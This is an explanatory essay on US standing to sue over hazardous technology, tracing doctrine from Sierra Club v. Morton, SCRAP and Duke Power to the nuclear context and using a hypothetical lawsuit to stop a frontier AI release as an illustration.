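# Standing to Sue over Hazardous Technology in the United States: From Sierra Club v. Morton to Frontier AI

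## What standing is and what a plaintiff must show

Standing is the rule in American law that determines who may bring a dispute to court. If the plaintiff (the person suing) lacks standing, a federal judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Suppose a company is about to release a powerful AI system, and a stranger with no contract or other tie to the company thinks the system is dangerous. If the stranger sues in federal court to stop the release, the judge will first consider standing and will dismiss the case if the stranger lacks it, even if the stranger is right about the danger.

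The rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies" but defines neither word. Judges have long read the words to mean that courts settle actual disputes between parties and do not give general opinions on the law. When President George Washington asked for a legal opinion in 1793, the justices told him that federal courts do not give such advice. Justice Brett Kavanaugh recounted the episode in the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). In that case, doctors and medical associations wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to restore tighter limits on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. Kavanaugh quoted the late Justice Antonin Scalia, who said a plaintiff must be able to answer the question "What's it to you?" The Court ruled against the doctors because they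 had no sufficient answer.

The Court's main reason for the rule is the separation of powers. If anyone could sue over any policy, judges would end up supervising the whole government, a job the Court thinks belongs to elected officials. A practical reason is that a plaintiff with a personal stake brings the judge a set of facts as well as an argument.

### Injury, causation and redressability

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury in fact, causation and redressability. The Supreme Court gave this test its standard form in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992).

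Injury in fact is harm to the plaintiff that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. A tenant whose ceiling leaks onto her bed has such an injury, but a passer-by who only disapproves of the plumbing does not. "Concrete" means real rather than abstract. Common examples are bodily harm, lost money and damaged property, but the harm need not be physical or financial, and an injury to constitutional rights also counts. "Particularized" means that the harm affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way. A complaint that the law is being broken or that policy is bad, which the plaintiff shares with every citizen, is a generalized grievance. Strong feeling or moral conviction does not turn it into an injury.

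"Actual or imminent" means that the harm has already happened or is likely to happen soon. This requirement matters most to a plaintiff who wants an injunction, a court order telling the defendant to do something or to stop. That plaintiff must show a sufficient likelihood of future injury, not just past harm. The Supreme Court has described the required likelihood in two ways, as "certainly impending" and as the looser "substantial risk". Much of the litigation over hazardous technology concerns risks that may meet the second standard but not the first.

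A plaintiff can also claim a procedural injury, the omission of a step the law requires, such as an environmental study. This counts only if the missing step protects one of the plaintiff's own concrete interests.

Causation means that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and not to the independent choices of others. The tenant can sue her upstairs neighbor if the water comes from his pipe, but not if it comes from rain through the landlord's roof. Causation is harder to show when the harm also depends on someone else's decision. In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court said a causal chain can fail because a link is speculative, meaning that no one can confidently predict how the other people involved will behave, or because the chain is too long, even if each step is predictable. Kavanaugh gave the example of a federal agency that raises a speed limit from 65 to 80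 miles per hour. An emergency-room doctor may well see more crash victims as a result, but she cannot sue.

The stranger in the AI example could easily run into both problems. If she fears that criminals will use the new system to attack a hospital's computers, the criminals' decision comes between the release and the harm. She would have to show that they are likely to do this and that the attack is likely to harm her.

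Redressability means that a court order would probably cure or reduce the injury. For example, an order to mend the pipe would stop the drip. Redressability usually follows from causation, since stopping the cause of a harm typically stops the harm, and the Court has said that most disputes over standing are about injury and causation. But a plaintiff can show causation without redressability if the defendant caused an injury that no order can now undo.

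### Who has to prove it, and when

The party who brings the case into federal court, normally the plaintiff, has the burden of proving standing. The amount of proof required increases as the case moves through the stages set out in *Lujan*.

The plaintiff starts by filing a complaint, a written statement of what happened and what she wants. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it at once, general allegations of injury can be enough, because the judge presumes that specific facts support them. The next test is usually a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial. The plaintiff must then support her allegations with specific facts in sworn statements or other evidence, though the judge takes those facts as true for the purpose of the motion. If the case goes to trial and the defendant disputes the facts, she has to prove them.

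A plaintiff can therefore survive the first stage and fail later on the same point. A complaint might allege that an AI system will probably be used to steal the plaintiff's medical records. By summary judgment, the plaintiff needs sworn statements showing which records are at risk, where they are held, and why this system makes the theft likely.

### What standing is easily confused with

A plaintiff needs a cause of action as well as standing. A cause of action is the legal rule that gives her a claim, such as a statute that allows people in her position to sue. Beske (2026) notes in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that the two concepts are not identical, though many judges and scholars have argued that they should be.

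A plaintiff can have standing without a cause of action, or a cause of action without standing. In *Lexmark International v. Static Control Components* (2014), a dispute about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court considered who may sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The Court wrote that a consumer tricked into buying a disappointing product may well have an injury in fact, but she has no claim under the Act because its false-advertising provision protects commercial interests in reputation and sales. Beske's article describes the reverse case. In 2003 Congress barred merchants from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt, and let customers sue for up to $1,000 without proof of loss. The statute expressly gives these customers a cause of action, but since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v.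 Ramirez*, nearly every federal court to consider such a suit has dismissed it or sent it back to state court, on the ground that the extra digits had not yet harmed anyone.

Ripeness is about whether a dispute has developed far enough for a court to decide it, whereas standing is about whether this plaintiff is the right person to sue. A dispute is unripe when too much still depends on events that may never happen. The two requirements overlap a good deal for future harms, since an injury too speculative to be imminent tends to make the lawsuit premature as well. But if a company has said only that it might one day build a system to replace a particular firm's product, the firm's suit would probably be premature even though the firm has an obvious personal stake.

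Standing also does not depend on how strong the plaintiff's legal claims are. A trial judge in Texas thought the mifepristone plaintiffs were likely to succeed on every claim, and a federal appeals court agreed with him about the FDA's changes of 2016 and 2021. The Supreme Court then found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether the FDA had acted lawfully. Some of their supporters had argued that if these doctors could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court answered that this is no reason to find standing, and that some questions may never reach a judge.

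### Suing a federal agency

Many of the leading standing cases are suits against the government, and many of those rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that allows a person harmed by a federal agency's action to ask a court to review it. Where no other statute provides for review, the action must be final, meaning roughly that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences. Courts cannot review an action under the APA if another statute rules out review or if the law leaves the matter to the agency's discretion.

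The Supreme Court introduced the phrase "injury in fact" into the law in a case of this type, *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970). Companies that sold data processing sued the federal regulator of national banks for letting the banks sell it too. The Court held that the companies had standing because the new competition caused them "injury in fact, economic or otherwise". *"Standing" and Remedial Rights in Administrative Law* (Nelson, 2019) traces the whole modern doctrine on court review of agency action to this decision.

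The 1970 decision also set a second test, which requires the interest the plaintiff wants to protect to be "arguably within the zone of interests" that the relevant statute protects or regulates. The data processing companies passed because the banking statutes dealt with what business banks may do, and the companies competed for that business. Judges treated this test as part of standing for decades, until the Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark* that it is used to determine whether Congress gave the plaintiff a cause of action. The test is lenient under the APA, where it stops only plaintiffs whose interests are so remote from the relevant statute's purposes, or so much at odds with them, that Congress cannot reasonably have meant to let them sue. It can be much stricter under other statutes, as the example of the tricked consumer shows.

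The APA gives the stranger no claim against the AI company she wants to stop. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an "agency" as an "authority of the Government of the United States", and the chapter on court review uses the same words. A private company is not such an authority, so its decision to train or release a model is not agency action, however large the consequences for the public. If a federal agency had to approve the release first, its approval would be agency action, much as the FDA's approval of a drug is. The stranger would then be challenging the government's regulation of someone else, and the Court treats standing in such cases as possible but ordinarily substantially more difficult to establish. Without an agency decision to challenge, she needs a claim against the company itself from another source, such as a consumer protection statute or nuisance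 law.

### When the plaintiff is an organization

Suits over hazardous technology often come from organizations, which have two ways to establish standing.

Associational standing allows an organization to sue for its members. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had forbidden closed containers of apples to carry any grade except the federal one, and this hurt growers in Washington, whose own state grades were equal to the federal ones or better. Some growers were paying 5 to 15 cents a container to blot out the Washington grade. The commission that promoted their apples sued on their behalf, and the Court let it do so because it met these conditions:

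- its members could have sued in their own right (the growers were losing money);
- the interests at stake were germane to its purpose (it existed to protect the market for Washington apples);
- neither the claim nor the remedy required individual members to take part (one order against the North Carolina law would help them all).

The last condition suits requests for an injunction better than claims for damages, because each member's loss usually needs its own proof. Congress can make an exception, and in 1996 the Supreme Court allowed a union to seek damages for its members under a federal statute requiring advance notice of plant closings. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing separately in the mifepristone case, doubted that the Constitution permits associational standing at all, but the *Hunt* test remains the law.

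Organizational standing is an organization's right to sue for harm to itself. The organization must show the same injury, causation and redressability as an individual. The usual example is *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord gave false information about vacant apartments to black employees of a housing group. The lies directly interfered with the group's counseling service for people looking for homes. In a newer example from April 2026, the Supreme Court held that a religious nonprofit had a present injury when New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed personal information about its donors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026).

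The medical associations in the mifepristone case claimed as an injury the money they had spent on studies and petitions opposing the FDA. The Supreme Court replied that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant. By the same reasoning, a group that warns the public about AI cannot count the cost of its warnings as an injury.

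### State courts

Article III binds only the federal courts, so each state decides who may sue in its own courts. Beske finds that a growing number of states are voluntarily moving toward the federal rules. In 2023, for example, Indiana's supreme court used federal standing cases to interpret the separation-of-powers clause of the state constitution. Other states let more plaintiffs sue. In 2025, a California appeals court let a borrower sue under a federal debt-collection statute without showing the concrete harm that a federal judge would have required.

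The same complaint can thus fail in federal court and go forward in state court. In 2023 a federal judge in North Carolina found no injury in fact in one of the suits over credit card receipts and sent the case back to state court. A plaintiff who doubts she can meet the federal test has reason to start in state court. Several of those who asked judges in 2026 to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, filed there first.

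## Sierra Club v. Morton (1972): a ski resort and the need for personal injury

*Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) established the rule that concern about a harm does not by itself entitle anyone to sue over it. The Sierra Club, a large and expert conservation group, challenged a planned ski resort and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because it had not alleged that the resort would hurt the club or its members. The decision also made it easier to sue over the environment, because the Court accepted that damage to scenery can be an injury.

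### The valley and the complaint

Mineral King is a valley in California's Sierra Nevada with Sequoia National Park on three sides. Congress made it a game refuge in 1926. The Forest Service, which managed the land, invited bids for a ski resort in 1965 and chose Walt Disney's company from six bidders. In January 1969 it approved a plan for a $35 million complex of motels, restaurants, parking lots and ski lifts that could take 14,000 visitors a day. California would build a 20-mile highway to the resort, with about nine miles of it crossing the national park.

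The Sierra Club at first supported the project. According to Angela Fernandez's 2023 Jotwell review of Daniel Selmi's history of the case, the Club changed its mind as younger board members came to think it should protect wilderness rather than help people develop it. In June 1969 the Club sued the federal officials in charge of the permits. It did not sue Disney, partly because the company could afford many lawyers and partly because the public loved it; one member compared suing Disney to suing "motherhood, the Flag, and the Boy Scouts."

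The Club argued that the Forest Service was evading a federal statute that limited long-term resort permits in national forests to 80 acres. The Service planned to put the hotels on 80 acres under one permit and the lifts and other facilities on nearby land under a second. The Club also argued that a highway to a ski resort served no purpose of the national park, that officials had failed to hold proper hearings, and that a power line through the park needed approval from Congress. A trial judge thought the claims serious enough to block the permits temporarily. The appeals court reversed his order, partly because it thought the Club lacked standing.

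The complaint devoted one paragraph to standing. It described an organization of about 78,000 members with "a special interest" in conserving parks, game refuges and forests, but did not say that any of them had been to Mineral King. Members did go there, and other conservation groups told the Supreme Court about the Club's regular camping trips, but the Club chose not to rely on those visits. Its lawyers feared that if they based the case on a few campers' lost enjoyment, the government would reply that such a small private loss could not justify stopping a project meant to benefit the public. So the Club sued as a representative of the public. Fernandez, citing Selmi's book, adds as another reason that the fishers, campers and guides who used the valley were likely to favor the development.

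The transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1971) shows how hard it was to limit this theory. Justice Potter Stewart asked the Club's lawyer, Leland Selna, whether Stewart could form a club called Friends of Walt Disney Productions and join the case on the other side. He also asked about a man of 75 who had shared the Club's interests since he was five, and Selna thought the man could sue on his own. Justice Harry Blackmun asked whether the Club could sue over a nuclear plant on the Mississippi River. Selna said he would have to find out whether the Club had any expertise there. Erwin Griswold, arguing for the government, said that if the Club had standing, so did anyone who claimed an interest in a controversy. He saw no reason why a group of fifty thousand should qualify if a group of three did not.

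### What the Court decided

The Club lost by four votes to three in April 1972, with two justices not taking part. Stewart, writing for the majority in *Sierra Club v. Morton*, accepted that harm to the scenery and wildlife of Mineral King could be an injury in fact. The data processing companies that won standing in 1970 had complained of lost business, but Stewart said courts can also protect aesthetic and environmental well-being, and that these interests deserve no less protection because many people share them.

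But a plaintiff must "be himself among the injured". The resort would directly affect people who used the valley and the park, and the Club had not said that its members were among them. Stewart wrote that a mere "interest in a problem" is not enough, however long an organization has had it and however well it understands the problem. If the Sierra Club could sue on that basis, he saw no objective way to turn away any other sincere group, however small or new, or an individual with the same interest.

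The Club's lawyers feared that alleging a personal injury would limit the arguments they could make, but Stewart said it would not. A plaintiff needs a personal injury to get into court, but once there she can argue that an injunction would serve the public interest. A single camper could therefore have raised every argument the Club wanted to make.

The Court was interpreting the words "adversely affected or aggrieved" in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Decides the Mineral King Case* (1972) noted that the opinion avoided Article III, and described this as good news for environmental groups because it left more room for later suits. That room is gone, because courts now apply the rule as part of Article III. The Supreme Court relied on the case in its 2024 mifepristone decision when it said that an abstract interest in a problem does not give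 standing. In 2025 a federal judge applied the rule about expertise to an AI safety advocate who had sued OpenAI.

### What happened to the valley

Stewart had pointed out in a footnote that the Club could ask the trial court for permission to amend its complaint, and it did so within three months. In July 1972, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the Club add allegations of injury to its own aesthetic, conservational and recreational interests, along with individual plaintiffs who said they met the Supreme Court's test. The judge found that the new allegations fell "well within" what the Supreme Court required.

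He also allowed a new claim under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. NEPA had taken effect in January 1970, after the Club first sued. The government's one good remaining argument was that the appeals court had not only found no standing but also thought the Club's original claims weak. In September 1972 the judge ruled that the appeals court's view of those claims did not settle the matter and that the suit could proceed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972).

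Disney never built the resort. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that began as the Sierra Club's legal defense fund, gives the amended lawsuit much of the credit. Selmi's history, as Jotwell summarizes it, puts more weight on transport. Nobody could settle whether to bring so many skiers into the valley by a bigger road or a cog railway, and political support for the project collapsed. Both accounts could be right, because a lawsuit that delays a project gives its other problems time to emerge. In 1978 Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park.

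### The dissents

In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas proposed a federal rule allowing lawsuits in the name of a natural object that faces destruction. Under that rule the valley itself could have sued, and Douglas said the case would be better named *Mineral King v. Morton*. He cited "Should Trees Have Standing?", a 1972 article by the law professor Christopher Stone, which proposed that courts appoint guardians for forests and rivers, much as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. A river's guardian could sue over damage to the river even if no one downstream had been harmed, and any money won would go toward restoring it.

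Douglas thought this was less strange than it sounds, because the law already lets ships and corporations be parties to lawsuits. He also distrusted the alternatives, because he thought federal agencies tended to fall under the influence of the industries they regulated and Congress was too remote and slow to step in often.

Douglas's proposal still needed someone to speak for the valley, and he had in mind people who knew it well, such as those who hiked or fished there. He said the law might treat people differently if they had merely been caught up in environmental news. Under his rule, a hiker would act as a spokesman, and the judge would consider the damage to the valley instead of the hiker's lost enjoyment. This would help most with places that few people visit. The idea offers less to someone who fears a danger to people in general, because people can already sue in their own names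 but often lack an injury that sets them apart.

Blackmun suggested two ways to let the case continue. The more cautious was to restore the trial judge's order on condition that the Club immediately amend its complaint. The bolder was to let an organization with a "provable, sincere, dedicated, and established" record sue over environmental issues without showing an injury to its members. Justice William Brennan agreed with the bolder option. Blackmun was not worried that this would bring too many lawsuits, because he trusted judges to use restraint, but judges would have had to decide which groups were sincere and established enough. Stewart's questions about the Friends of Walt Disney Productions suggest why the majority did not want judges to make that decision.

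Blackmun also doubted that the people nearest the valley would defend it. A local resident who worked as a guide or handyman might expect business from the skiers, and might regret the crowds only after the resort had opened.

### Does it matter if the group has to find a hiker?

The injury requirement can look like a formality. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, reportedly asked, "Why didn't the Sierra Club have one goddamn member walk through the park"? Jotwell's review of Selmi's book recounts the remark, along with Selmi's finding that courts denied standing to relatively few environmental plaintiffs in later cases. In 1972, the Environmental Law Reporter predicted that groups would add individual plaintiffs and continue their lawsuits. A quick survey of pending cases showed that most already had at least one.

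Stewart answered that the rule makes "at least a rough attempt" to leave the decision to sue with people who have a direct stake in the result. A plaintiff who camps beside the route of the new road can also give the judge facts about the road's likely effects. And the rule keeps out people whose only complaint is that they disagree with the government. Griswold had warned at the Supreme Court argument that without such a limit, different people in different parts of the country could in theory bring a thousand suits over one decision.

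These are reasonable aims, but the rule does little to achieve them in a case like Mineral King. The Club already knew the valley well, and it could choose the hiker, hire the lawyers and decide what to argue. One hiker would have been enough, so the rule would not have prevented the suit or narrowed it much.

The rule matters much more when the harm has no particular place, because then nobody is in the hiker's position. The Environmental Law Reporter identified this problem within months of the decision, giving radiation, pesticides and air pollutants as examples. These may seriously endanger the whole population even though the risk to any one citizen is very small and uncertain. The journal hoped that lower courts would allow such cases, since Stewart had written that the rule would not stop courts from protecting public interests.

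The rule's weakness seems to be that it is easy to satisfy when a project threatens one piece of land and hard when a small risk falls on everyone. How widely a risk is spread has little to do with how serious it is or how well a plaintiff would argue the case.

### United States v. SCRAP (1973): from freight rates to litter

In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court applied the rule generously to plaintiffs who did claim a personal injury. The suit came from five law students who had formed a group called Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures. Nearly all the country's railroads wanted to add a 2.5% surcharge to their freight rates, and they expected the surcharge to bring in about $246 million a year. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated the railroads, let it take effect without a detailed study of its environmental effects. The students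 argued that NEPA required one.

The students' claim to standing depended on a long chain of events. The surcharge would make scrap more expensive to ship, so manufacturers would use less recycled material and more new timber and ore. Some of the extra logging and mining might happen around Washington, D.C., where the students hiked, camped and fished. Some of the unrecycled waste might end up in the parks there. The students also said they would breathe dirtier air and pay higher prices and taxes. The railroads replied that a general increase would leave scrap as competitive as before, and that past increases had not reduced shipments of it.

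Five of the eight justices who took part found that the students had standing. Stewart, again writing for the Supreme Court, admitted that this causal chain was much weaker than the link between a ski resort and the valley under it. But the students, unlike the Sierra Club, had said that they used the places at risk. They had standing even though everyone who breathed the nation's air could claim a similar injury. If sharing an injury with many people ruled out standing, Stewart wrote, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody".

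The injury could also be small. The government wanted to limit standing to people whom an agency's action had "significantly" affected, and Stewart refused. He pointed to earlier cases in which the plaintiff had only a $5 fine or a $1.50 poll tax at stake, and quoted a legal scholar's remark that "an identifiable trifle" is enough.

Much of the result depended on timing, because the railroads had asked the judge to dismiss the case at the start, when the students only had to allege facts they might later prove. Stewart warned that a complaint must be more than "an ingenious academic exercise in the conceivable", but said that if the allegations were false, the railroads should have asked for summary judgment. White dissented, writing that the injuries were remote and speculative and that the Court was close to letting citizens sue over any government decision they disliked.

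The students won on standing but lost their injunction. The trial court had stopped the railroads from collecting the surcharge on recyclable goods, but the Supreme Court reversed because Congress had given only the Commission the power to suspend freight rates. In January 1973, while the appeal was pending, the trial court had also refused to halt a later increase on other goods, even though the students had already won on standing there. It refused partly because the danger to the environment seemed too speculative and the railroads badly needed the money.

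The Environmental Law Reporter (1973) read the Supreme Court's decision in *SCRAP* as support for the trend toward looser standing rules. Later majorities have viewed the decision much less favorably. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the Court said it had gone to the very outer limit of the law. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never since followed *SCRAP*'s expansive approach, and that the case was irrelevant at summary judgment, when a plaintiff needs specific facts. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in a climate case in 2007, treated *SCRAP* as an example of how easily courts can manipulate the standing rules.

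The Court has never overruled *SCRAP*, so a plaintiff with a long causal chain can still cite it when a defendant moves to dismiss early in the case. But she would also have to show that her chain is not too long under the mifepristone decision.

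## Duke Power (1978): neighbours of nuclear plants challenge a cap on accident liability

The plaintiffs in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) lived near two planned nuclear plants and objected to a federal law that limited what they could recover after a nuclear accident. Although no such accident had happened, the U.S. Supreme Court found that they had standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release a little radiation even in normal operation. The Court did not decide whether the danger of an accident was itself an injury.

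### The cap and its challengers

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The companies thought a major accident was very unlikely, but the damages could have been far more than they or their insurers could pay. They told Congress that they would leave the industry unless it limited their liability. Congress did so in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, of which about $60 million would come from private insurance and $500 million from the federal government.

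The cap was still $560 million in 1978, but most of the money would now come from the industry. After an accident, the operators of 63 plants would pay $5 million per plant, or $315 million. Insurance would cover another $140 million and the government the last $105 million. To protect victims, Congress had also required the companies to give up defenses after a serious accident, such as the argument that they had not been negligent. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public.

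Duke Power was building the McGuire plant in North Carolina and the Catawba plant in South Carolina. In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived close to the sites sued the company and the federal nuclear regulator, now called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They asked the court to declare the liability cap unconstitutional. They estimated in their complaint that they would recover only about 2.5% of their losses after a disaster. An expert testified that homeowners could not buy insurance against such a disaster because the nuclear industry had used up nearly everything private insurers were willing to risk.

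Nobody knew how likely such a disaster was. A 1975 study for the NRC estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor per year of an accident causing about $100 million in property damage. It estimated a 1 in a billion chance of an accident that would cost about $14 billion, 25 times the cap, and kill 3,300 people soon afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency published a critique of the study.

These odds made standing look difficult. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies*, a comment on the trial court's decision, noted that the Act's compensation rules apply only after an accident. In theory, it was hard to see how anyone could challenge them beforehand.

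### How the neighbors got standing

The trial judge held four days of hearings on standing and ripeness. He found that the plants would have several immediate effects on the plaintiffs:

- small releases of radiation into the air and water;
- a "sharp increase" in the temperature of two lakes that people used for recreation;
- interference with normal use of the Catawba River;
- a threatened fall in the value of nearby property;
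- reasonable fear, already present, about radiation and its effects on their descendants;
- the continual threat of an accident without adequate compensation.

He put the damage from a core melt or other major accident in a separate category of potential effects.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, relied on only part of this list. He said warming the lakes was the kind of environmental and aesthetic harm the Court had already accepted in *Sierra Club* and *SCRAP*. The radiation also seemed to him a direct and present injury, since the health effects of even small doses were uncertain. These harms were enough for an injury in fact, so Burger left open whether the possibility of an accident, or present fear of one, would also count.

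Causation was harder to show. The plants would warm the lakes, but the plaintiffs were challenging the liability cap, so they had to show that the plants depended on it. The trial judge had found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the cap.

Much of the evidence for this came from the industry. In 1956 and 1957, companies told Congress flatly that they would not take part in nuclear power without a limit on liability. By 1975 the large utilities were less definite, but smaller parts makers, architects and engineers still treated the cap as critical. Duke had told Congress that suppliers wanted the right to cancel their contracts if the cap ended. At the hearing, a Duke executive said he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but that several firms had told him they would not supply Duke's nuclear program unless the Act stayed in force.

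The Supreme Court could reject the trial judge's finding only if it was clearly wrong, and Burger thought the evidence supported it. If a court struck down the cap, suppliers would probably pull out, Duke would probably not complete the plants, and the lakes would not be heated. The industry had told Congress for two decades that suppliers would pull out without a cap, so Duke was poorly placed to deny it in court.

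The defendants also argued that without the Act the government might have built nuclear plants itself, with the same effects on the neighbours. Burger replied that private companies were in fact building these plants, and that a plaintiff does not have to disprove speculation about what Congress might otherwise have done.

He quickly concluded that the case was ripe. An accident would settle many of the scientific questions, but it would not help a court decide the legal one. Waiting would leave the neighbors without relief from their present injuries and the industry in doubt about its liability.

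### Why the injury did not have to match the legal argument

The plaintiffs' injuries came from warm water and radiation, but their legal argument was about compensation. The defendants said the injuries had to be connected to the legal argument, relying on *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), which requires a taxpayer who challenges federal spending to link her status as a taxpayer to the constitutional limit she says Congress broke.

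Burger confined that requirement to taxpayer suits and said that injury and redressability are enough in other cases. The Court sometimes turns away people who rely on someone else's rights, partly because the other person may not want to assert them, but these plaintiffs were relying on their own.

This fits Justice Stewart's point in *Sierra Club* that a plaintiff with a personal injury may also argue for the public interest. If winning the suit keeps the lake cool, a neighbor benefits whichever legal argument succeeds.

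The defendants' rule would have made the cap almost impossible to challenge before an accident. The only injury that matched the plaintiffs' main argument would have come from an accident causing more than $560 million in damage, so they could not have sued on that argument until one happened.

*Duke Power* therefore allows people to challenge a decision about a catastrophe on the basis of an everyday injury. This approach may also interest neighbors of AI data centers. But it works only for people harmed by a project's ordinary operation, and only if winning would probably stop that harm. A family living well downwind of the McGuire plant might have lost its home in an accident, but it could not have based standing on harm to the lakes unless it used them.

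### Did the Court stretch the rules?

Three justices agreed that the trial court's judgment for the plaintiffs could not stand, but would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was valid.

One of them was Stewart, who had written both *Sierra Club* and *SCRAP*. He called it "sheer speculation" that a major accident would ever occur, and he did not see how an interest in the local water temperature could entitle anyone to challenge a law on liability for such an accident. The lawsuit could protect the plaintiffs' lakes only by eliminating the plants.

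Justice John Paul Stevens objected that almost every project needs financing, and that many statutes, including tax laws, make financing possible. He doubted that a utility's neighbors could challenge every such statute. Justice William Rehnquist's main objection was about jurisdiction. He thought the plaintiffs' real claim was against Duke under North Carolina law, and that the cap would matter only if Duke raised it as a defense. He also saw no useful order a court could give the NRC, because the agency could do nothing for the neighbors if Duke chose to go ahead without the cap.

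Stevens thought the majority had been so accommodating because its decision would remove doubts about an important statute. He accepted that this was good for the country, but he called the decision an advisory opinion and wrote, "We are not statesmen; we are judges." The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) makes a similar criticism in its title.

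Burger's own opinion gives some support for this. One of his reasons for deciding the case at once was that delay would prolong the uncertainty the Act was meant to end. Dismissing the suit would also have erased the ruling against the cap but left nervous suppliers unsure whether the cap would survive the next challenge. In that sense, the industry gained more from the finding of standing than the neighbours did.

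However, the neighbors in *Duke Power* had proved their causal chain at a hearing, while the students in *SCRAP* had only alleged theirs. Stevens's point about financing is harder to answer, because Burger did not say where the principle stops. The need for proof may be enough of a limit in practice, since few plaintiffs could show that a project would probably collapse without a particular statute.

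### Why the neighbors lost

The plaintiffs mainly argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The trial judge had agreed. He found that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged companies to be careless, and gave victims nothing in return for losing their right to full damages.

The Supreme Court reversed. Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He admitted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, since no one could know what an accident would cost. But Congress had chosen $560 million as a starting point, believed an accident costing more was extremely unlikely, and promised to act if one happened. He did not think the cap would encourage carelessness, because companies still had to go through a demanding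 licensing process and an accident could bankrupt the utility that caused it.

Burger also thought victims got a fair exchange. Without the Act they could have sued for unlimited damages, but they might not have collected much. Expert testimony suggested that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay no more than $200 million before becoming insolvent. The Act assured victims of a larger fund and did not require them to prove fault.

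The plaintiffs replied that this was no exchange, because without the Act there would be no plants and no accidents to compensate. The same fact had given them standing, but it did not help them here. Burger said they had never had a constitutional right to be free of nuclear power, only a right to sue for harm it caused them, which the Act had replaced with a reasonable substitute. An equal protection claim, that the Act unfairly put the burden of nuclear power on accident victims, failed for similar reasons.

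### Three Mile Island and the fear of an accident

In *Duke Power*, the Court did not decide whether fear of an accident can be an injury. Its next major case about such fear did not settle the question either, because the Court decided that case by interpreting an environmental statute.

On March 28, 1979, a serious accident damaged one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The other reactor was offline for refueling, and the NRC ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the agency could determine whether it was safe to run. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, said a restart would harm the mental health of people nearby. The group asked the NRC to study this harm under NEPA, the environmental statute that the Sierra Club and the *SCRAP* students had also used, but the NRC refused. In 1982 a federal appeals court sided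 with the residents, ruling that psychological health deserves the same recognition as other aspects of health, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC*.

The Supreme Court reversed in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. Rehnquist's opinion read NEPA as covering only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in the physical environment. The alleged harm to residents' health would come from their perception of the accident risk created by the restart. Rehnquist accepted that this harm might be real, but he found it too remote for the statute because a risk is not itself a physical change.

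Dougherty (1983), writing in the Environmental Law Reporter, found little fault with the result but said the opinion left questions unresolved. He argued that NEPA's history gives health effects the highest priority.

The decision concerns what an agency must study, not who may sue. A resident with severe anxiety could still argue that she has an injury in fact, though she could not use NEPA to make the NRC consider her anxiety. *Duke Power* supports that argument only weakly. Burger mentioned people's worry about radiation when he explained why the emissions were an injury, but the plants in that case were certain to emit some radiation. He did not say that worry about an accident would be enough without emissions.

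### Getting a hearing at the NRC

Someone who objects to a nuclear plant usually starts at the NRC rather than in court. The Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to hold a hearing on a license if "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and to admit that person as a party. Article III does not bind agencies, but the NRC generally applies the courts' standing rules to decide whose interest is affected.

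The NRC makes an exception for people near a reactor. In cases about building or operating one, it presumes that a person has standing if she lives or often spends time within a certain distance of the reactor, commonly 50 miles. She does not have to show how an accident would reach her or how likely it is. For many other nuclear facilities, the distance depends on what the facility handles and how far its hazards could spread.

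This proximity presumption makes standing easier to establish than *Duke Power* did, because the possibility of an accident is enough. A resident 40 miles from a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing because a serious release might reach her home, whereas the neighbors of the McGuire and Catawba plants had to show that the plants would warm nearby lakes.

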